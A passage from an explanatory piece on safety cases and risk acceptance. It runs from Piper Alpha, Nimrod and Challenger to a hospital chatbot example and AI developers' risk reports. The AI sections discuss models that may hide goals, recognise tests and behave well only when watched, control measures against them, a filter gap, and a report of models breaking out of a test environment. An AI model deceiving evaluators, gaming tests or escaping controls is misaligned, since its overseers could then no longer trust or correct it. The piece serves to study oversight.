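The law has already led to one public dispute over a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models that are highly capable of hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI can change the wording as long as it publishes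 a justification within 30 days.

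## How does a safety case justify accepting the risk that remains?

The chatbot entry in the last example ended with "Residual risk: low. Acceptable" but gave no reason for accepting the risk. A safety case supplies that reason. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its intended reader, such as a regulator or a senior official, can refuse permission, so the argument has to persuade someone who starts out doubtful.

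### From oil platforms to hospitals

In July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. At the time, inspectors mostly checked offshore platforms against detailed rules, and a platform could pass despite a danger that no rule mentioned. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every platform, much as British nuclear operators already did. Britain made this law in 1992, and offshore operators then had to find their own hazards and show that they had controlled them.

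Safety cases have since spread to railways, weapons and medicine. The National Health Service in England has long required the makers of health software and the hospitals that install it to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, which a named clinician must approve. Safety cases also appeal to people who work on AI, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules for it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

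A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a chatbot is acceptably safe for one hospital's patients. The context specifies the version of the chatbot, the patients, the staff on duty, and how much risk counts as acceptable. The top claim is too broad to test, so the author divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until a trial, a calculation or a record can support each one. Each division also needs an argument explaining why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one.

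Engineers usually draw the result as a tree, in one of two notations. The London consultancy Adelard developed claims-arguments-evidence, which puts claims in ovals and connects each claim to its support through a box stating the argument. Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York, calls the claims "goals" and puts them in rectangles. Parallelograms explain how the author divided a goal, circles hold the evidence, and boxes with rounded ends hold the context. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so readers can see a gap they might miss if it were a blank cell in a spreadsheet.

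Most of the sub-claims come from the hazard log. ASEMS tells British defence teams to treat the log as the primary source of the safety case's arguments, and to review it regularly for anything that weakens them. Each hazard gets a claim that its residual risk meets the limit. The safety case also needs claims that no single entry can support, such as that the team searched properly for hazards and that the combined risk is acceptable.

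The hospital's safety case might look like this in outline:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The chatbot is acceptably safe for adults who write to this hospital about their symptoms |
| Context | Model and escalation rule as of 1 December 2026; nurses on duty at all hours; the limit is fewer misses than the nurses' telephone line, which misses 2% |
| Argument | The hospital has found the credible hazards, and the risks meet its limits separately and together |
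| Claim from the first hazard | With the controls in place, the chatbot misses at most 1% of true emergencies |
| Evidence | Trial on 300 past emergencies, with no misses |
| Claim from the second hazard | A nurse answers every urgent message within ten minutes |
| Evidence | Records of waiting times, including the busiest nights |
| Claim about the search | Doctors, nurses and patients have looked for other hazards |
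| Evidence | Minutes of the sessions, and a comparison with incidents at other hospitals |

A doctor could accept all the evidence here and still reject the argument, perhaps because the telephone line is understaffed and therefore too low a standard to compare against.

### Why the trial needs 300 emergencies

The hospital replays old messages from patients who turned out to be having an emergency, and counts how many the chatbot and its rule miss. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching any one emergency would be 0.99, and the chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The hospital wants a chatbot that bad to have at most a 5% chance of a perfect trial:

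0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A trial of 299 emergencies without a miss gives 95% confidence that the chatbot's miss rate is at most 1%. The 95% describes the test, which would wrongly pass no more than one in twenty chatbots with a miss rate of 1% or more.

The chatbot in the original register would almost certainly fail, because its estimated miss rate after controls was exactly 1%. At that rate, it would miss about 3 of 300 emergencies on average and have a 5% chance of missing none. Estimating that the rate is 1% is much weaker than demonstrating that it is *at most* 1%.

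Suppose the hospital therefore adds danger signs to the rule until it catches 96% of the chatbot's misses, which lowers the true miss rate to 0.2%. The improved system would still have only a 55% chance of getting through 300 emergencies without a miss. If the hospital instead uses 773 emergencies and allows up to 3 misses, it gets the same 95% confidence, and the improved system passes 93% of the time. The hospital has to set the trial's size beforehand, because if it kept adding emergencies until the results looked good, the 95% would no longer hold.

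The hospital sees only 200 emergencies a year, so the small trial needs eighteen months of messages and the large one nearly four years. It could use messages from other hospitals, but their patients may write differently.

Suppose it runs the small trial on its own messages and the improved chatbot misses no emergencies. If only 30 of the 300 patients wrote in a second language, the trial still shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate for such patients is below about 9.5%. The archive also omits patients whose emergency nobody diagnosed, and they may be the ones who describe their symptoms most oddly. Several messages from one patient also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

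An emergency counts as caught in the trial once the message reaches a nurse, so the trial doesn't measure whether the nurse answers in time. Its results can also become outdated. If the company that makes the model updates it in March, the 300 successes no longer describe the system in use. Patients' behavior may also change, for instance if they learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply.

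Finally, the hospital needs evidence for the comparison itself. If the telephone line's 2% comes from one year with 4 misses in 200 calls, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At 0.5%, the nurses do better than the 1% that the hospital has shown for its chatbot.

### The same hazard in a model card

The chatbot's maker might describe this hazard in its model card with a very common kind of sentence. The table shows it next to the hospital's version.

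| | Model card | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | "The model may give inaccurate medical information and does not replace professional advice." | At most 1% of emergencies missed after controls; no misses in 300 past emergencies; acceptable because the telephone line misses 2% |
| What a reader can challenge | Whether the warning is prominent enough, and whether the card leaves out other dangers | How the hospital chose the 300; who decided which were emergencies; whether the 2% is right; whether beating the telephone line is enough; whether the tested version is the one in use |

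The card's sentence is true of every language model, so nobody can show that it is false. But if the chatbot missed 10 of the next 200 emergencies, that would refute the safety case.

### Arguments that a model can't, or that safeguards will stop it

Two papers from 2024 extended safety cases to the most capable AI models. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that a developer first specify the outcomes it must avoid, then work through the ways its system could cause them. They described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for models much more capable than people, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues explained how companies and regulators could use safety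 cases, and warned that much of the science needed to write them was missing. In their account, a safety case includes an objective that defines "safe enough", and this objective serves as the acceptance criterion.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks later that year in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, identifies the tasks each would involve, and builds tests to stand in for those tasks. If the model fails the tests, even with good tools and skilled prompting, the developer concludes that it can't give dangerous help. A critic can object that the list omits a kind of attack, that the tests are harder than the real tasks, or that the testers didn't draw out everything the model can do.

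An inability argument also fails once a developer can no longer show that its model lacks the dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. From then on, its case for releasing such models depended on the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how that kind of case could work. An imaginary developer hires skilled people to try to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It uses the result in a model that estimates how many would-be attackers would give up, and keeps updating the estimate after release. The company in the earlier cyberattack example needed safeguards that stop 19 attacks in 20. If its testers took two weeks to get past them, and it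 had grounds to think that only 1 attacker in 20 would persist that long, it could claim to meet the target.

The estimate of persistence is probably the weakest part, since companies know little about the people they are trying to deter. It also assumes that each attacker has to find their own jailbreak, but if somebody posts a working one online, the next attacker needs only minutes.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

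Companies have begun to write documents of this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as a practice exercise covering the company's models from the summer of that year. They judged the risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". They also published two reviews of the report, one of them by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

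The closest thing to a full safety case so far is the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Its claims correspond to three of the four kinds of argument from 2024. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that they probably don't have dangerous goals, and that its controls would probably stop them if they did. Anthropic also argues that its list of threats is sufficient and that there is little risk that someone deliberately built harmful goals into a model.

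The central claims fit into a small table:

| Kind of misalignment | How serious Anthropic thinks it is | Whether its controls would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The conclusion depends most on the last row, because Anthropic has only moderate confidence in its controls against a model with severe hidden goals that affect its behaviour everywhere. The case therefore relies heavily on no such model existing, a claim Anthropic supports with four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make hidden goals "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its examination of how it trained these models each make them "somewhat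 unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that hidden goals are "very unlikely".

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the evidence from its own assessment could be unreliable, and possibly the good record of earlier models too.

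After the security incidents described earlier, Anthropic raised its rating of the residual risk from February's "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had chosen the higher one to reflect uncertainty. Such caution is sensible after a surprise, but it means that a reader who checks every step of the argument still can't work out why the rating is "low" and not "moderate".

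The hospital's limit is 2%, so anyone can check whether 1% meets it. Anthropic has no such limit and accepts the risk because it judges that the benefits of its models justify it. Critics can disagree with that judgement, but they have no stated limit to check the risk against.

### The contractors nobody had counted

The chapter on chemical and biological weapons relies much more on safeguards and acknowledges a gap in them. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block dangerous biological questions. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

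Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence, but its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 would miss, much as the hospital's residual risk depended on what its rule missed.

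Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it retroactively raised February's rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Good filters could not have made the February argument sound, because some of the traffic never passed through them. The flaw was in the claim about the search for hazards. Anthropic rightly concluded that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this sort more likely.

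Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to review the misalignment chapter, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and described the chapter as largely faithful, but one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the data. A model that has seen a test in training may pass it without behaving well elsewhere, so the leak bears directly on the claim about hidden goals. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the chapter.

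### What METR found

Outside reviewers have less of a conflict of interest than a model assessing itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic claimed there that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

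According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had outgrown most of the relevant tests, so the claim about its abilities depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By the hospital's arithmetic, even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said that the model couldn't do the job, up to 17% of the whole staff might have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. METR also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating all of it.

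That objection became central to the August report. One trigger for the policy's threshold on automated research is that the pace of AI progress doubles. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was noticeably less sure, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

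METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the risk is high. Anthropic's report had understated how close the company was to that threshold.

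The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter if Anthropic had to show that it was safely below the threshold. The hospital had to show that its miss rate was at most 1%, and an estimate of exactly 1% wasn't good enough. By the same standard, an estimate just under 2 with wide uncertainty would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic instead treated the threshold as uncrossed until the evidence showed otherwise.

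The uncertainty is wide. METR's separate assessment of the company in October found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. Most of the team estimated about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published documents that the company had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra also noted that Anthropic had told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

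Reviewers depend on the terms a company gives them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

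For the November assessment, METR had much better access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, though it did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and publishing them could add to the risk under review. But removing them leaves the public with a claim, a rating and the word of a reviewer who has seen the evidence. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

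## Can a register or safety case be complete on paper and still fail?

METR read Anthropic's private documents before agreeing with its conclusions. By contrast, QinetiQ, a defence technology company and the independent adviser on the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, approved the manufacturer's work without reading any of the reports. In September 2006 one of those aircraft caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

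### The loss of Nimrod XV230

XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, took on fuel from a tanker during a mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguishers. Within minutes, a pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

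Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister specialising in aviation, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The most likely explanation for the fire was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. Engineers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the first duct in about 1969, a second connected to it in about 1979, and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. A duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

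By then the safety case was well under way. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. The work took four years and cost about £400,000. It did identify the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, a fire caused by the duct, and numbered it H73. But according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both. (The two groups overlapped, so the percentages can't simply be added.)

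BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open, many with only a vague recommendation for "further work". The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge, and its team did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

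The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". While H73 was open and unclassified, anyone who looked it up could see that nobody had assessed it properly. The rating was wrong but made the entry look finished, so the record was more dangerous than when the entry was incomplete.

Nobody consulted the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, about the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. They might have questioned the rating, since Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s.

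BAE responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). That may be strictly true, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, but it doesn't explain why BAE had left so many hazards open.

### Haddon-Cave's criticisms and Kelly's traps

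Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, obscure documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked whether a team had followed the procedure but not whether its argument was sound, and the finished document then sat unused on a shelf.

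The most damaging fault in the Nimrod safety case was that its authors assumed the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so people thought it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a formality. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it dated from before the 1989 refuelling equipment and the heavy use of Nimrods over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

These complaints were not new. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha, heard much the same ones at a later inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. One witness said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice.

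Haddon-Cave also summarises seven traps that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had described in *Are Safety Cases Working?* Some overlap with the faults above, such as treating the document as the goal or leaving it on a shelf. Others include dazzling readers with large, colourful diagrams and having too few people who can challenge an argument as well as write one.

The trap that matters most for a risk register is a claim such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported only by a pointer to the hazard log. Suppose the hospital with the symptom chatbot has 50 hazards in its log and makes this claim in its safety case. The diagram looks complete because the claim has evidence attached. To check it, a reader has to go through all 50 entries, and if the log were in the same state as BAE's, 20 of them would still be open. Even if all 50 were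 closed, the reader would still need to know why each control was good enough. The claim also doesn't cover any hazard that the hospital failed to identify.

A pointer to the log is useful as an index. The hospital could give its full argument for each of its few worst hazards, including missed heart attacks, and then the number of remaining hazards at each status. That would take perhaps two pages, and anyone signing them would see the 20 open entries.

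Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk rather than to assume safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. The armed forces would write them in-house, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff, and base them on a single risk register. The new name doesn't seem to have caught on, since the military aviation manual *MASSC Issue 3* still uses "safety case".

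More usefully, Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, recommended changing the claim itself from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled". An author can support a claim that the system is safe with thirty years of successful flights, but to show that the risks are controlled, the author has to start with a list of risks and explain what people are doing about each one.

### The Space Shuttle's written reasons

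Kelly also warned of the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author explains away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much. NASA's Critical Items List shows how this can happen even when a record includes reasons for accepting hazards, which most AI documents omit. The list covered Space Shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and each entry had a "rationale for retention", a written reason for keeping the part despite the danger.

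One entry concerned the joints of the two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber rings at each joint, called O-rings, were supposed to keep the burning gas inside. On 28 January 1986 a joint on the right-hand booster leaked soon after launch, and the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

NASA had known about the weakness for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that tests in 1977 had shown the booster joint bending open under pressure, which could leave the second O-ring useless as a backup. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting on that backup, and the revised entry in its critical items list gave the effect of a failure as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

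The rationale for keeping the Shuttle joint was that it was basically the same as the one on the Titan III, a reliable military rocket that used a single ring, and that tests had shown the first ring would seal. The comparison was weaker than it looked because tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas pressure off the Titan's ring, while the Shuttle had only putty in front of its first ring. The analysis also ignored temperature, although the rubber rings stiffen in the cold.

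NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, so its managers needed a waiver. Documents published by the Presidential Commission show that the Shuttle's programme manager, Glynn Lunney, approved the change after a telephone call, without convening the board responsible for such decisions. Headquarters granted the waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Changing the entry did not change what the managers believed, and Lunney later testified that he had assumed the second ring would work most of the time.

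### How the limit moved

When flights began to return with scorched rings, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worked out how much damage they could accept. They calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. They relied on that margin of about 6% to justify further flights.

One of Thiokol and NASA's controls was making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians checked the rings by forcing air between them, which could blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through in flight. At the original test pressure, the rings near the nozzle showed damage or leakage on 12% of flights. The figure rose to 56% after the first increase in pressure and to 88% after the second. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing at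 a lower one.

On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to eat into the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a "launch constraint" on the problem. Under the written rule, the constraint was to stay in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight.

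Mulloy then waived the constraint for all seven flights that followed over the next six months, the last of which was *Challenger*. He told the commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base". This is a much easier test to meet than the written one, and it gets easier over time because every damaged ring that comes back adds to the experience base. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this pattern the "normalization of deviance", and Haddon-Cave applied the phrase to the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

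The constraint applied only to the nozzle joints, but the joint that failed on *Challenger* was between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if NASA's analysis had proved wrong for one type of joint, it was suspect for the other too.

The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was lost were also weaker evidence than they seemed. By the same arithmetic as the hospital's trial, they showed with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight.

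### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that asking people to show that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias, because they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook the rest. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. According to the safety researcher Andrew Rae's summary of her view, a regulator who reads a persuasive case may pick up the same bias.

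Safety engineers disagree about how much this bias counts against safety cases in particular. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked Rae why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator don't suffer badly from it. Another contributor to the list argued in *Measurement + Control* that writing down one's reasons helps to combat bias because other people can then attack them, but also admitted that teams too often write the case after building the system, and that "not proper use of safety cases" becomes a weaker defence each time it is used.

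Nobody has good data on this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, found little empirical evidence that safety cases help and considered the worry about confirmation bias credible (*Safety Cases*, 2021). The Nimrod and Shuttle accidents are both consistent with Leveson's objection, but investigators study safety cases far more closely when a system has crashed.

The usual reply is independent challenge. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence alone isn't enough. An approval is informative only if the reviewer might have refused. Suppose that one system in ten has a fatal flaw, and that a careful reviewer approves 90% of the sound systems but only 20% of the flawed ones. (These figures are invented.) After an approval, the chance that the system is flawed falls from 10% to about 2.4%:

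(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

If reviewers approve everything, the chance stays at 10%, whether there is one reviewer or three. Before relying on an approval, a reader should therefore ask what the reviewer read and whether they have ever rejected anything.

A second reply is to record the best argument against accepting the risk beside the argument for it. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, recommended redesigning the Shuttle's joint in 1977. In January 1979 he drafted a memo, which a superior signed, calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to it. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol also disagreed about how far the joint opened, and sent the question to a "referee" for testing, which was still unfinished when *Challenger* flew. If the Critical Items List entry had included the dispute and a deadline for settling it, headquarters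 would have seen the objection when it considered the waiver. It might still have granted the waiver, but Lunney could hardly have assumed that the second ring would usually work without noticing that NASA's own engineers disagreed.

This also partly answers Leveson's objection, because whoever fills in the field has to look for reasons the system is unsafe. It works best if that person doesn't report to the author of the safety case. Otherwise, the field will probably contain weak objections that are easy to answer.

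### Hazards nobody has thought of

A safety case can also fail because it can only deal with hazards that somebody has identified, and the list for a general-purpose AI model is bound to have gaps. The Nimrod's engineers had three decades of experience with one type of aircraft, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They also find that most organisations don't list the possible kinds of misuse systematically.

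Searching harder for hazards would help, but no search can prove that a list is complete. Developers can also set operating limits and monitor the system in use to reduce the damage from hazards they have missed.

An operating limit keeps a system within conditions that people have tested. The commission estimated that the joint that failed on *Challenger* was at around 31°F on the morning of the launch. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and the coldest test firing at 40°F. In laboratory tests the year before, a squeezed rubber ring sprang back at once when released at 100°F, took 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not recovered after ten minutes at 50°F. A rule against launching in colder conditions than NASA had already tried would have stopped the flight, even if nobody had understood what cold does to rubber. Thiokol's engineers proposed a minimum of 53°F on the evening before the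 launch, but their managers withdrew the recommendation after NASA objected.

A chatbot might similarly be limited to adult patients at one hospital, in languages that the trial covered, while a nurse is on duty. A more powerful model might need limits on who can use it and which tools it can reach. Such limits are expensive for companies that sell their models as good for almost anything. They can also fail, as OpenAI found when its models broke out of a test environment in 2026, so a limit needs evidence that it works, just as any other control does.

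Monitoring can reveal a hazard by its effects before anyone knows the cause. If an update pushed the hospital's chatbot back up to 10 missed emergencies a year, or about one every five weeks, staff who checked what it had told each patient who arrived late would probably notice within a few months. By then, two or three patients would have waited too long. Monitoring that detects a hazard only after people are harmed wouldn't work for a harm such as a biological attack, where the first case could be catastrophic.

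Monitoring also doesn't help if the system records nothing, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, or if people see the warning and carry on. NASA inspected the shuttle's O-rings after nearly every flight and found the damage, but it had no limit that its managers would respect once the damage exceeded it.

### What extra fields can and cannot prevent

Better records could have exposed several of these failures earlier:

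| What happened | Field that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The ministry and QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work with 40% of hazards open | The number of open and unclassified hazards, next to the signature |
| The ministry's team rated H73 "Tolerable" | Evidence for the rating, and the name of a maintenance engineer who had checked it |
| NASA's rationale ignored the cold | The conditions in which the rationale holds |
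| Ray's objections went unanswered | The strongest objection, the reply, and a deadline for settling any dispute |
| Mulloy waived the constraint flight after flight | A count of waivers, and a number after which flights stop |

Each field adds to the length that Haddon-Cave complained about, so an organisation should probably require every field only for its most serious hazards.

No extra field on a form would have made QinetiQ read the reports or BAE disclose what it had left undone. A team that already believes an aircraft is "safe anyway" will fill in any form to match that belief. A form also can't provide time or money. In the chapter of his review titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% while the Nimrod team was at work. A former senior officer told him that getting ahead had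 previously depended on airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

A count of waivers would not have stopped Mulloy either, unless someone else had been watching the count. He had imposed the constraint himself and had the authority to waive it, and his superiors apparently didn't know it existed.

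## Who has the authority to accept a risk?

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the Shuttle's boosters for NASA, imposed the launch constraint on their joints, judged whether each new flight was safe enough, and waived the constraint. He was accountable for the risk, checked it and accepted it, but these jobs are safer when different people do them.

In the hospital with the symptom chatbot, the software lead and the head nurse run the controls. The head of the emergency department is accountable for the whole risk, and the medical director accepts the risk that remains. The hospital's register entry named nobody to challenge them. A doctor from another department could do this by checking the trial and recording any objections before the medical director signs.

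Someone who has spent months building an escalation rule is a poor judge of whether it is good enough. The head of the emergency department knows the risk well but wants the chatbot to succeed, because it shortens the queue. The doctor who checks the trial should be free to object without answering for the delay, so shouldn't make the final decision. The medical director can weigh the chatbot against other uses of the hospital's nurses and money, which a department head can't do.

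If a small organisation doesn't have enough suitable people to separate these roles, it can probably let one person run a control and own the risk, as long as somebody else accepts the risk, so that the owner isn't judging their own work.

AI companies often combine these jobs. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the safety policy, proposes changes to it, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and approves decisions to develop or release models. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken its own rules, though staff can send these reports to someone else. Unsurprisingly, outside raters couldn't tell whether an earlier version of this role owned the risks or only advised on them.

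### The US defence rule

In the American armed forces, the larger a risk is, the more senior the person who accepts it must be. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering military systems, requires a program's lead systems engineer to document that the right official has accepted each risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

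| Level of risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Air Force | Yes |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium or low | Program manager | No |

The rule is still current. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the Department of War (as the department now calls itself), still included the 2020 version without changes in late August 2026. Some of the job titles are out of date. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive offices, each as the "single accountable official", as Lopez (2026) reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers portfolio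 acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), so serious risks there presumably now go to them.

Engineers set the level by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), a briefing on Air Force policy, gives the example of code 1C, which counts as high. The 1 means the accident could kill someone, and the C means it is likely to happen at some point in the system's life. On this scale, the hospital's two missed emergencies a year would almost certainly be a high risk. The medical director could accept it only with the agreement of someone of equal standing who represented the patients.

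The rating therefore determines who can accept the risk. A program manager who rates a risk "medium" keeps the decision, while one who rates it "serious" has to take it to a superior and to the users. The instruction reduces the temptation to underrate risks by involving the users' representative throughout the process, so that the representative can dispute the rating before anyone acts on it.

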